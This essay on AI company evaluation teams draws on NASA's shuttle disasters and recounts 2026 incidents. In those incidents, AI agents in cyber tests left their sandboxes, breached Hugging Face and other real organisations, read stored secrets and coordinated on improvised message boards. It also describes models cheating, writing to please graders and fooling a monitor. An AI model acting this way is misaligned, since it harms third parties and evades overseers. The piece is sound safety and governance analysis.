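During Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit a wing. According to AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, a set of lessons for chemical engineers, NASA staff found the strike on video the next day but couldn't persuade the shuttle's managers that it was dangerous. Nobody made a formal effort to check the damage, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth.

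Foam had hit the shuttle many times before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) says foam may have come off on every mission. At one spot on the tank, it had come off on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam and doubted it could have been the cause, saying NASA had been "comfortable with it". The board found that people throughout the organisation had tolerated foam strikes without sufficient engineering justification, and that the programme's safety staff had not spoken up.

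Those staff were in a poor position to object. The programmes they checked paid for their work. The staff could not run their own tests to challenge an engineering assessment, and they usually heard about a problem only after engineers had defined it as serious. NASA also had an outside safety panel, which was more independent but inspected too rarely to make up for these weaknesses.

In 1986, the Presidential Commission noted that no witness to the decision to launch Challenger had mentioned NASA's safety staff, and that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference. It recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and let each centre keep a safety organisation that reported to the centre's director.

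An internal evaluation team at an AI company also depends on funding from the company it checks, but it can choose and run tests that the model's developers did not ask for, and it can look at raw results before anyone has decided which ones are serious.

The Board's agreement with Vaughan is not independent support for her theory. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she worked on the Board's staff and largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The long record of foam strikes and the funding of the safety staff are firmer evidence, because they don't depend on her interpretation.

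### Was the deviance really normal?

Vaughan first studied Challenger because she expected to find misconduct, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She came to think that people had mostly followed the rules. The Commission was more critical, concluding that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, later wrote a book accusing some people at both organisations of being untruthful. But much of what he describes happened after the accident, so it is weaker evidence of why they launched.

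It seems too strong to say, as Vaughan also does, that everyone at NASA knew about the damaged rings and their history. The two most senior managers in the launch process told the Commission they had not known about Thiokol's objections, the constraint, or its six consecutive waivers on earlier flights. The chief astronaut called the O-ring "the secret seal". Officials have an obvious reason to say such things after a disaster, and engineers had briefed NASA headquarters on the erosion in detail five months earlier. Even so, many people knew much less than the booster team did.

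Another objection is that some engineers never accepted the damage. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, called for a redesign in 1977. Boisjoly warned in a July 1985 memo that a failure could kill people. By that winter, Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, believed the company should stop shipping rockets, though he admitted he had not told "the right people". These engineers still considered the damage abnormal, but they couldn't stop the flights.

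The dispute matters in practice because the remedies differ. If people have stopped noticing an anomaly, protecting those who speak up won't achieve much, since nobody thinks there is anything to report. Somebody new has to look at the old decisions. If people see the danger but managers overrule them, a fresh look at the records won't be enough, because the objectors need power or protection. NASA probably had both problems, and an evaluation team should assume it could have both too.

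### Rules as limits and rules as resources

Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research on workplace safety rules and found two views of them. On the classical view, people at the top write comprehensive rules that limit what workers may do, and breaking a rule is bad behaviour that managers should suppress. On the other view, skilled workers make and adapt rules on the spot, and competence is largely the ability to fit a rule to the situation. Hale and Borys want organisations to learn from both, and in a companion paper they propose managing rules mainly by monitoring how people use them and adapting them.

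An evaluator who only follows a script may ignore a strange answer because the script has no place for it, while one who improvises may notice the answer but produce results that nobody can compare with those for the previous model. It makes sense to keep the rules for finding failures fairly loose and the rules for handling them strict.

#### The case for strict rules

A stricter launch rule might well have saved Challenger, though the accident is often told as a story about too much procedure. The launch director told the Commission that if he had known about the 53-degree limit, "we wouldn't have launched". He expected such a limit to be in the launch rules, where it would have bound everyone. A fixed limit also spares an engineer from winning the same argument again late at night with a customer on the phone.

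Strict rules also make lapses easier to see. Because Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on launches, investigators could count how often he waived it, but not how often people had informally decided not to worry. NASA's procedures required staff to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but nobody did, which is a reason to enforce that rule.

Research on compliance gives some further support. According to a Government of Alberta report, workers who deliberately break procedures are two to three times as likely to make unintentional errors. Breaking the rules may not cause the errors, since bad procedures or a rushed workplace could cause both. The report also says that deliberate rule-breaking occurs in nearly half of daily operations even in the most reliable organisations, often because of problems with procedures, training or work pressure.

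#### Safety clutter

Even people who favour strict rules have reason to want fewer of them. The safety researchers Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues (2018) use the term safety clutter for procedures, documents, roles and activities that are done in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. Clutter accumulates when organisations duplicate a check, apply it to work that doesn't need it, or specify it in more detail than anyone can use. It also tends to stay, because adding a safety activity after a scare is easy but few managers want to be responsible for removing one.

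An AI company could produce clutter in the same ways. Two teams might ask for nearly identical risk forms, or a tiny update might go through every test designed for a new model. Clutter takes time, and it can also hide a warning among forms that nobody reads. In October 1985, Ebeling complained that Thiokol's O-ring task force was "creating more instructional paper than engineering data". According to Vaughan, overburdened reporting systems muted signs of danger before the Columbia accident as well.

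### The same pattern in AI companies

Several writers have applied these ideas to AI. In an essay that Willison recommended in December 2025, Johann Rehberger discussed prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. He argued that companies were getting used to running systems they knew to be vulnerable because such attacks had not yet caused a famous disaster. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum post, contrasts Challenger with NASA's response to the fatal Apollo 1 fire. After the fire, NASA stopped, redesigned the spacecraft and changed how staff raised concerns, despite competition from the Soviet Union. Both pieces are suggestive, but neither is a study of how an evaluation team works.

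Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a nonprofit, did a more detailed analysis. They applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a composite AI company based on public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, they focused on AI agents that write much of a company's software. They described how oversight could weaken through sensible everyday decisions, such as granting more exceptions to access rules, removing monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keeping the same review requirements as the volume of code grows. If the agents also write tests, those tests can have the same blind spots they are supposed to catch.

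The researchers worked from public descriptions, so they identified ways oversight could weaken but did not show that it had weakened at any particular company. Their method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under pressure, which would be wrong if an agent were deliberately evading its controls.

### Checks for an evaluation team

After the Columbia disaster, NASA hired a contractor to survey its staff about the agency's culture. Only 40% responded, and Vaughan doubted that such a survey could find the main problems, because insiders can be blind to parts of their own culture. An evaluation team's records are a better place to start looking for such problems. Someone who took no part in the original decisions should read them, perhaps twice a year.

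#### Do thresholds move after results?

The reviewer should compare every threshold change with the results that came just before it. A change made after seeing results can be justified, because a surprising result can reveal a broken test. But the team should judge the model that prompted the change by the old threshold and apply the new one only to later models. If the test is broken, staff should repair it and run it again instead of reinterpreting the score.

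Ride's question is useful here too. Suppose staff predict that a model will solve at most 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and it solves 40%. Even if they find a good explanation for that result, they should also review every other prediction they based on the same reasoning.

#### Does anyone count the exceptions?

Six consecutive waivers look very different when reviewed together than when each is considered alone. Whoever approves an exception should therefore see how many similar ones the company has already granted, and each exception should expire unless someone produces new evidence for renewing it. Mulloy could both impose a constraint and waive it, so the constraint was little more than a reminder to discuss the problem.

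Each exception also needs a named person who can end it. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers looked at companies' public documents and found a role that could approve a model for temporary use before an audit was complete, but none responsible for withdrawing it.

NASA eventually created a group to re-examine recurring problems that engineers had already judged harmless. An AI company could do this on a small scale by taking ten old findings marked "accepted" and asking a new employee whether the reasons for accepting them still make sense. If the usual reason is that the company has always done it this way, the team has probably come to treat a problem as normal.

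#### Who has to prove what?

Before the results arrive, a company should write down what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. If the developers have to show that a model is safe enough, an evaluator's worry won't be dismissed just because the evaluator can't quantify it. The company also has to specify how much evidence is enough, because nobody can prove that a model will never fail, and a company that demanded such proof would soon start making exceptions.

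A reviewer can read the minutes of release meetings to see whether the burden of proof has shifted to the evaluators. The clearest sign is that people ask the evaluators for numbers but accept general confidence from those who want to release the model. The reviewer should also check that charts include the uneventful tests, since NASA managers missed the effect of temperature before the Challenger launch by leaving out the flights without damage.

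#### Can staff log something that has no category?

NASA's booster team did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it in the system that would have alerted senior managers. An evaluation team can test its own reporting system by submitting a made-up but plausible oddity, such as a model that becomes unusually formal when a user mentions a lawyer, and checking whether anyone responds. One person should know about the exercise so they can stop it before staff waste days on it.

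The reviewer should then look at how entries are closed. A problem should stay open until someone has fixed it and confirmed the fix, or until a named person has accepted the risk in writing. If many entries are closed in the week before a release, or because they are old, the log is mainly being used to keep releases on schedule.

#### Does the team ever retire a test?

A team that has added tests for two years without removing any probably has some it doesn't need. But removing every test that has never raised an alarm would repeat one of the mistakes the Oxford and SaferAI researchers described. A test for a rare disaster may be worth running even if it raises no alarm for years.

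When a test finds nothing, a positive control helps to show whether the failure is absent or the test can't detect it. If the test misses the failure in a model known to have it, staff should repair the test or drop it. If the test detects the failure, it is worth keeping if it takes few resources, while a more demanding test could run less often or only after relevant changes in training.

The people whose release a test might delay should not decide alone whether to drop it. When the team drops a test, it should record the reason and the hours saved, and spend at least some of those hours on open-ended testing. Otherwise managers may treat every dropped test as a way to shorten the schedule, and evaluators will have good reason to defend even useless tests.

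## Acting on early warnings

Recording a warning sign is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. In the weeks before OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI staff noticed several warning signs and let testing continue. At Anthropic, models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests, and nobody noticed for months. Better monitoring is the obvious remedy for Anthropic's failure, but it would have helped OpenAI less, because staff there had already seen part of the problem.

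### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The attack happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which carry out long computer tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards, as is usual in such tests. The agents were trying to get the test's answers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part.

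In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI published a chronology detailed enough to reconstruct most of what its staff saw and did:

| Date | What staff saw | How they classed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | OpenAI has not said | Agents kept using the message board |
| 27 June | A scan of the research network, which responders traced to agents in ExploitGym that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | Heavy agent activity continued |
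| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software service | A security incident | Staff shut the service down, rebuilt it and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, that an intruder had got in | A possible risk to OpenAI's own data | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | Unusual requests involving internal accounts | Unexpected model behaviour, with no known link to Hugging Face | Staff began stopping ExploitGym |
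| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | A probable link to the breach | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began containing the damage |

The attack itself took place between 11 and 13 July, after OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about and resumed testing.

Hugging Face's security team recognised the breach first and had begun containing it before OpenAI contacted them about its models, but they did not know whose agents were responsible. The two companies worked that out together on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI's responders found, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

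OpenAI (2026) announced the incident the next day and wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was true of the 19 July alert, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. The announcement did not mention the warning signs from May and June. Outsiders learned of them from the technical report, which prompted the Axios article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

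### What OpenAI missed and what it let pass

Some of the failures were in detection. Agents posted the first note on the message board on 12 May, and a team noticed about two weeks later. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, but OpenAI lists no alert between then and 19 July, a period that covers the entire attack. OpenAI's records already showed that cheating had increased during the training of the main research model, and that agents had increasingly shared information they were not supposed to share, but staff found these trends only when they later reviewed the training.

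In an August update, OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on the internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, because it considered those the riskiest. It gave lower priority to an evaluation of a research prototype, even though it had removed safeguards from the model for the test.

The decision of 27 June was a failure to act. The monitoring tool had worked, and responders had traced the activity to its source. They had not discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software service the previous evening, though a longer investigation might have revealed it. But they knew that agents in a supposedly isolated test were leaving messages for each other and using a shared service to move around the network.

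On 5 July staff acted quickly, but they mainly treated the problem as a software flaw. They closed the holes, reported one to the software's maker and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. By 8 July agents had created another. Some of these agents ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use, so the model had probably already picked up the habit, which repairing the service could not undo.

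OpenAI's partial explanation for why nobody connected the events is that unexpected behaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that understanding it can take experts from several teams. That seems right, since an internal team made the observation in May, on-call staff handled the June event and incident responders handled the July one. OpenAI has not said whether the team in May told anyone else, or why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. One possible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so a network scan can look like part of the task. If so, the decision to continue resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, though a few weeks of records are weak evidence that staff had grown used to such behaviour.

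OpenAI now uses automated monitors that examine models' written reasoning and actions during training and evaluation. It says this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. That claim comes from applying the system to a case its designers had already studied. Even if the claim is correct, OpenAI could have gained more time by acting on the confirmed finding that the human responders had two weeks before the breach.

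However, stopping one run in June might not have been enough. In July OpenAI took the whole service offline, and agents were misusing its replacement within three days. A pause would have helped only if it had covered the other tests and training that used the same service, and had lasted until somebody understood why agents kept misusing it.

### How much is hindsight?

OpenAI's staff had to judge the alerts that led up to the attack among all the others, without the hindsight that now makes them easy to pick out. The company has not published how many alerts its staff received in those weeks or how many similar ones proved harmless, so outsiders can't tell how much any one alert stood out.

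This objection is convincing for the earliest signs. The first note on the message board was a request for a missing file, and a busy engineer could reasonably have found it funny. The objection is also convincing for 17 July, because Hugging Face has many customers and OpenAI had no obvious reason to suspect its own models. The unauthorised internet access in May is harder to excuse, since it broke a rule that the test environment was supposed to enforce, but OpenAI has published too little about what the team saw for outsiders to judge the team's response.

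The objection that responders had too many alerts to spot the important one is weaker by 27 June, because by then they had opened it and understood much of what it meant. They had to decide what to do about a confirmed finding when there was no sign yet of harm to anyone outside. Continuing was a mistake, but a competent person could have made it.

The objection hardly applies to 5 July. Responders found an unauthorised account and clear evidence that agents had taken control of the service. Because the intruder was the system under test, and OpenAI was about to run it again, it was not enough to fix the flaw and carry on, though that might have been enough if the intruder had been an outsider. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

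The alert of 19 July is a clearer test, because staff could have acted on it without knowing about Hugging Face. The monitoring tool raised it at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Staff would have prevented most of this if they had stopped the tests within half an hour, even if they did not yet understand what was happening.

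### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to check whether its own models had reached the internet during cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first week of that search, and Anthropic published a longer assessment in September.

| Date | What Anthropic's staff saw | What they did |
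|---|---|---|
| January to 22 July | No sign of a problem | Continued testing |
| 23 July | Transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet | Stopped all cyber evaluations the same day |
| 24 July | Three incidents, the earliest from April | Notified the testing partner and tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July; published on 30 July |
| August | A fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed | Searched far more widely |
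| September | Evidence that the models had disregarded signs that their targets were real | Revised the company's explanation of the incidents |

In each incident, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and that its task was to break into a fictional target. But Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests, had left the internet connection on. In the most damaging case Anthropic found in July, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

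Anthropic received no alert that it could have acted on. It and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither had checked the connection carefully. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the environment. The company monitored some risky evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had worked hard on security that spring, at one point moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but had paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

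The evidence was already in the transcripts, where Opus 4.7 wrote in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real. The runs in the four incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live would have had plenty of time to intervene. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the attacks either, so they could not have warned it.

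Anthropic's tests for bad behaviour had not detected the problem. Its staff had never given a model a hacking exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. They have since added such an exercise, but expect other gaps to remain.

#### What Anthropic paused and changed

After stopping its cyber evaluations, Anthropic paused the riskier parts of training on unreleased models for several weeks. By the end of August, it had resumed cyber evaluations and most of the training, but some high-risk training tasks were still waiting for human review or better monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI had also paused work over safety concerns. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) had reported that pause in mid-August.

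Anthropic now runs a live monitor that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits and monitor every run.

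The rule about solvable tasks also fits what happened at OpenAI. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to look for another way to succeed, so staff who find such a task before running a test have an early warning.

### Four clients of one testing company

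Irregular had also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached outside systems because of a misconfigured environment. Google's cases became public later. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, a Gemini model broke into three companies during tests in May.

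For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, at least one incident began when a fictional target shared its name with a real company or website. In a post reported in CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, Irregular said it normally checks that its invented names are not real ones, and blamed human oversight for the failure. It promised clearer documentation, better monitoring of its logs and faster sharing of information. It also argued that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, which is a fair point, but everyone involved then has to know that the access exists. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted that Irregular had not said how many incidents there were.

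Four competitors had the same blind spot because they had hired the same supplier, but they reacted differently. Anthropic published its cases within a week of finding them. Google learned of its cases from Irregular in late July, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, and confirmed them publicly only after The Wall Street Journal asked. It had informed the three affected companies and federal authorities, but did not think the incidents warranted public disclosure, because they had caused no harm. Google also did not regard them as misalignment, since Gemini had stopped each time it detected that it was in a real system.

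Anthropic's later work gives a reason to doubt that reassurance. Its own research model had also stopped, and in July the company presented this as an encouraging sign. But when staff reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. Google's model stopped all three times, which is better evidence than a single case but still a small sample.

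### A procedure for handling anomalies

These cases suggest a procedure that an evaluation team could adopt without waiting for better monitoring. The team makes one person responsible for anomalies and sets a deadline for explaining each one. It also searches for earlier cases, pauses when it has no explanation, and discloses the anomaly afterwards. OpenAI could have done most of this in May 2026.

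#### One owner

Any team that notices an unexplained event should report it to one named person, who has a deputy for nights and holidays. That person keeps a single log of what the system did, which model and test were involved, and which assumption the event contradicts. At OpenAI, such a person could have opened the log on 5 July and found the May and June observations of the message board.

OpenAI plans to specify which teams must join the response to such incidents and who may decide to pause work. That is an improvement, but listing several teams does not make any one of them responsible for the problem, so they can all easily neglect it. The arrangement has failed if two teams turn out to have separate records of the same behaviour.

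#### A time limit

OpenAI aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

The rule depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. In a hacking test, staff could dismiss a network scan as part of the exercise. A better question is whether the system did something that its environment was supposed to make impossible. If a model without internet access reaches the internet, somebody's belief about the environment is wrong, even if no harm has occurred. Asking this would have singled out the May observation, the June alert and all of Anthropic's incidents. The question is especially useful for an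 evaluation team because the team can ask it without having predicted the failure.

Less alarming oddities can wait longer, perhaps a working day, but not indefinitely. Some small ones deserve a strong response. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that had never mentioned one. They decided the model was learning to please its graders, discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

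A deadline also encourages people to dismiss alarms. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly rejected its monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Whoever dismisses an alarm should therefore write down why, and a colleague should recheck a sample each month. If staff close most alarms just before the half-hour deadline, they are probably doing so to meet it.

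Reviewers should look at what a model did before they read its explanation. When Anthropic tested a new type of monitor on its past incidents, it found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake in July, and later wrote that they should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what it had written.

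#### A search for similar events

Before closing an anomaly, the owner should search for others like it, starting with the same model and environment. On 27 June, a search of OpenAI's internal reports for earlier use of a message board might have turned up the May observation, if the team had written it down. Two sightings a month apart would have been harder to treat as a quirk of one test.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but it missed a group of them. Staff discovered the gap in August only because they were gathering material for an outside investigation by METR. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

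The known incidents thus served as a positive control, and any company can use the event that prompted its search in the same way. The owner should also expect to search more than once, because more incidents may come to light. Engadget reported that OpenAI had since disclosed another attack by its agents in May, on RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

#### A rule for pausing

The pause should cover every run that uses the same model or environment, because stopping only one lets the others continue. It is easy to miss one. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another version still running. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt all tests of a given type across the company. A team should try out such tools before it needs them.

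Staff can pause on fairly weak evidence, because a short pause usually causes little disruption. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations when transcripts suggested that a model might have reached the internet, a day before it confirmed the incidents, though the news from OpenAI had admittedly made it more alert. Longer pauses are more disruptive but can also be useful. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system that managed them, and during that time it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems.

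Restarting needs a stricter standard. After 5 July, OpenAI could explain how agents had taken over its service, and it had blocked that route, but it had not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for such routes. Before restarting, the owner should be able to explain why the model behaved as it did, or what will catch the behaviour if it happens again. If the same behaviour returns within days of a restart, the team's fix did not address the cause.

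#### Disclosure

The affected organisations should hear first, and quickly, because they may need to change stolen passwords. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend. Other companies that might have the same problem, including everyone who uses the same supplier, should hear next, followed by the public.

The events that followed OpenAI's public disclosure are the best argument for telling the public. Two days later Anthropic began its search, and three days later it had found incidents going back to April that neither the company nor its supplier had noticed. If Irregular or one of its clients had caught and reported the first case in January, the others might have checked their own tests months earlier.

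No law required OpenAI to start this chain. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, argued in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that no existing policy on advanced models would have required anyone to inform the public or even a government. Toner pointed to industries where incident reporting rules keep such information from staying inside one organisation. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week it published its technical report, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

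A company that discloses quickly will get some things wrong. OpenAI first called its research model "pre-release", then explained a week later that it had never planned to release it. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but in September it concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Companies should publish dates, systems and actions promptly, label any explanation as provisional, and give a date for the next update. Before an incident occurs, they should write a rule for when to disclose, based on what the model did. Google stayed silent because there had been no harm, but the same open connection had already let another company's model into a database of real people's records.

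## Setting reporting lines and the power to stop a release

On-call staff can pause a test on their own authority, but stopping the release of a finished model is harder because other people have already promised it to customers and investors. At that point, an evaluator needs a good argument, but the outcome also depends on who sets the evaluators' pay and budget, who reads their findings before anyone edits them, and who can overrule them. These arrangements depend largely on the team's position in the company.

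### Under research, under safety or under the board

Most companies mix these arrangements, but the unmixed versions make the differences easier to see:

| Evaluators report to | Who sets budget, pay and promotion | Who sees unedited findings | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of research | Head of research | Head of research, who decides what goes further | Head of research, then the chief executive |
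| Separate safety executive | Safety executive, within a budget from the chief executive | Safety executive, and the chief executive on request | Chief executive |
| Board committee | The committee | The committee and management, at the same time | The full board |

Evaluators who work under the head of research hear about new models first. In July 2026, OpenAI moved its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

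A safety executive who also has authority over research can enforce a safety decision without asking somebody else to give the order. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that when OpenAI tightened its security requirements in August, Glaese said people would be unable to proceed with their work until training runs met the new standard.

The drawback is that one person weighs the evaluators' doubts against the research schedule, and nobody else might ever learn that the two conflicted. The evaluators also compete for money with the research they check. NASA's safety staff were in a similar position before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, because the programmes they checked paid for their work.

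When evaluators report to a separate safety executive, such conflicts come into the open, because that executive's disagreements with the head of research have to go to the chief executive. The evaluators' promotions also no longer depend on someone who is judged on producing new models. But the chief executive can still dismiss the safety executive, and the team can lose most of its influence if the safety executive leaves.

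Reporting to a board committee best protects the evaluation team's independence, provided that the committee actually hires the head of evaluation and approves the team's budget. Internal auditors work this way in many large companies. The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends that the chief auditor report to the board on the substance of the work and to an executive on everyday administration.

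The same institute's *Three Lines Model* (2020) divides these roles into three lines. The people who make a product are the first line, and they manage its risks as they work. Risk specialists are the second line, and they advise and challenge the first. Internal auditors are the third line, independent of management, and they check whether the other two are doing their jobs.

An internal evaluation team belongs in the second line. If the same executive runs research and safety, the first two lines both report to that executive, and challenges between them may never reach the chief executive. A board committee that approves releases does not fully serve as a third line, since it would later have to audit decisions it had taken part in.

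### Who can stop a release in late 2026

#### OpenAI

OpenAI has two boards. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

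OpenAI said in August that the leaders of its research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). It was denying a Financial Times report that it had dissolved its Preparedness team and moved the senior staff into other teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, treats the matter as disputed. Both accounts could be partly right, because a team can keep its name while its members work in separate groups.

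OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board sits above them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which the state did not object to OpenAI's restructuring, sets out the committee's powers. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed to a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. On such matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

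The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critique by advocates who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. The testimony is the best public evidence that anyone above OpenAI's management can stop a release. But OpenAI has not said which models were involved, and the testimony doesn't show what would happen if the chief executive refused a request.

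The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had staff of their own. Without their own staff, they depend on the company to tell them what it has found. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the improvised message board that OpenAI's agents used before the attack on Hugging Face. The nonprofit could fix the staffing problem itself, because the company's agreement with the California Attorney General requires it to supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides.

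Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, but Kolter does not. In September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano, who is also a member of the committee, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

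OpenAI's history is a reason not to rely on formal powers alone. In November 2023 its board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, and within four days an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought him back. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety, so the episode did not test the board's power to stop a dangerous model, but it showed how quickly staff and investors could defeat a board acting within its legal rights.

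Reporting lines for safety work at OpenAI have also changed often. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* gives much of the early history:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI disbands its Superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI, and both leaders leave |
| July 2024 | OpenAI moves Aleksander Mądry, head of Preparedness, to work on reasoning |
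| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, adviser on readiness for advanced AI, resigns, and OpenAI breaks up his team |
| Early 2025 | Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gives up the post; OpenAI spreads preparedness work across teams and puts governance under the Safety Advisory Group |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, announces his departure; the safety teams move under Glaese |

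Evaluators need to know whom to tell about a problem, even though each change may have had a good reason and a company growing this fast is bound to reorganise. A former employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which should have five members with no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders helped select the first trustees and kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

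The trust chooses people who could stop a release rather than stopping one itself. Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's prospectus did not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

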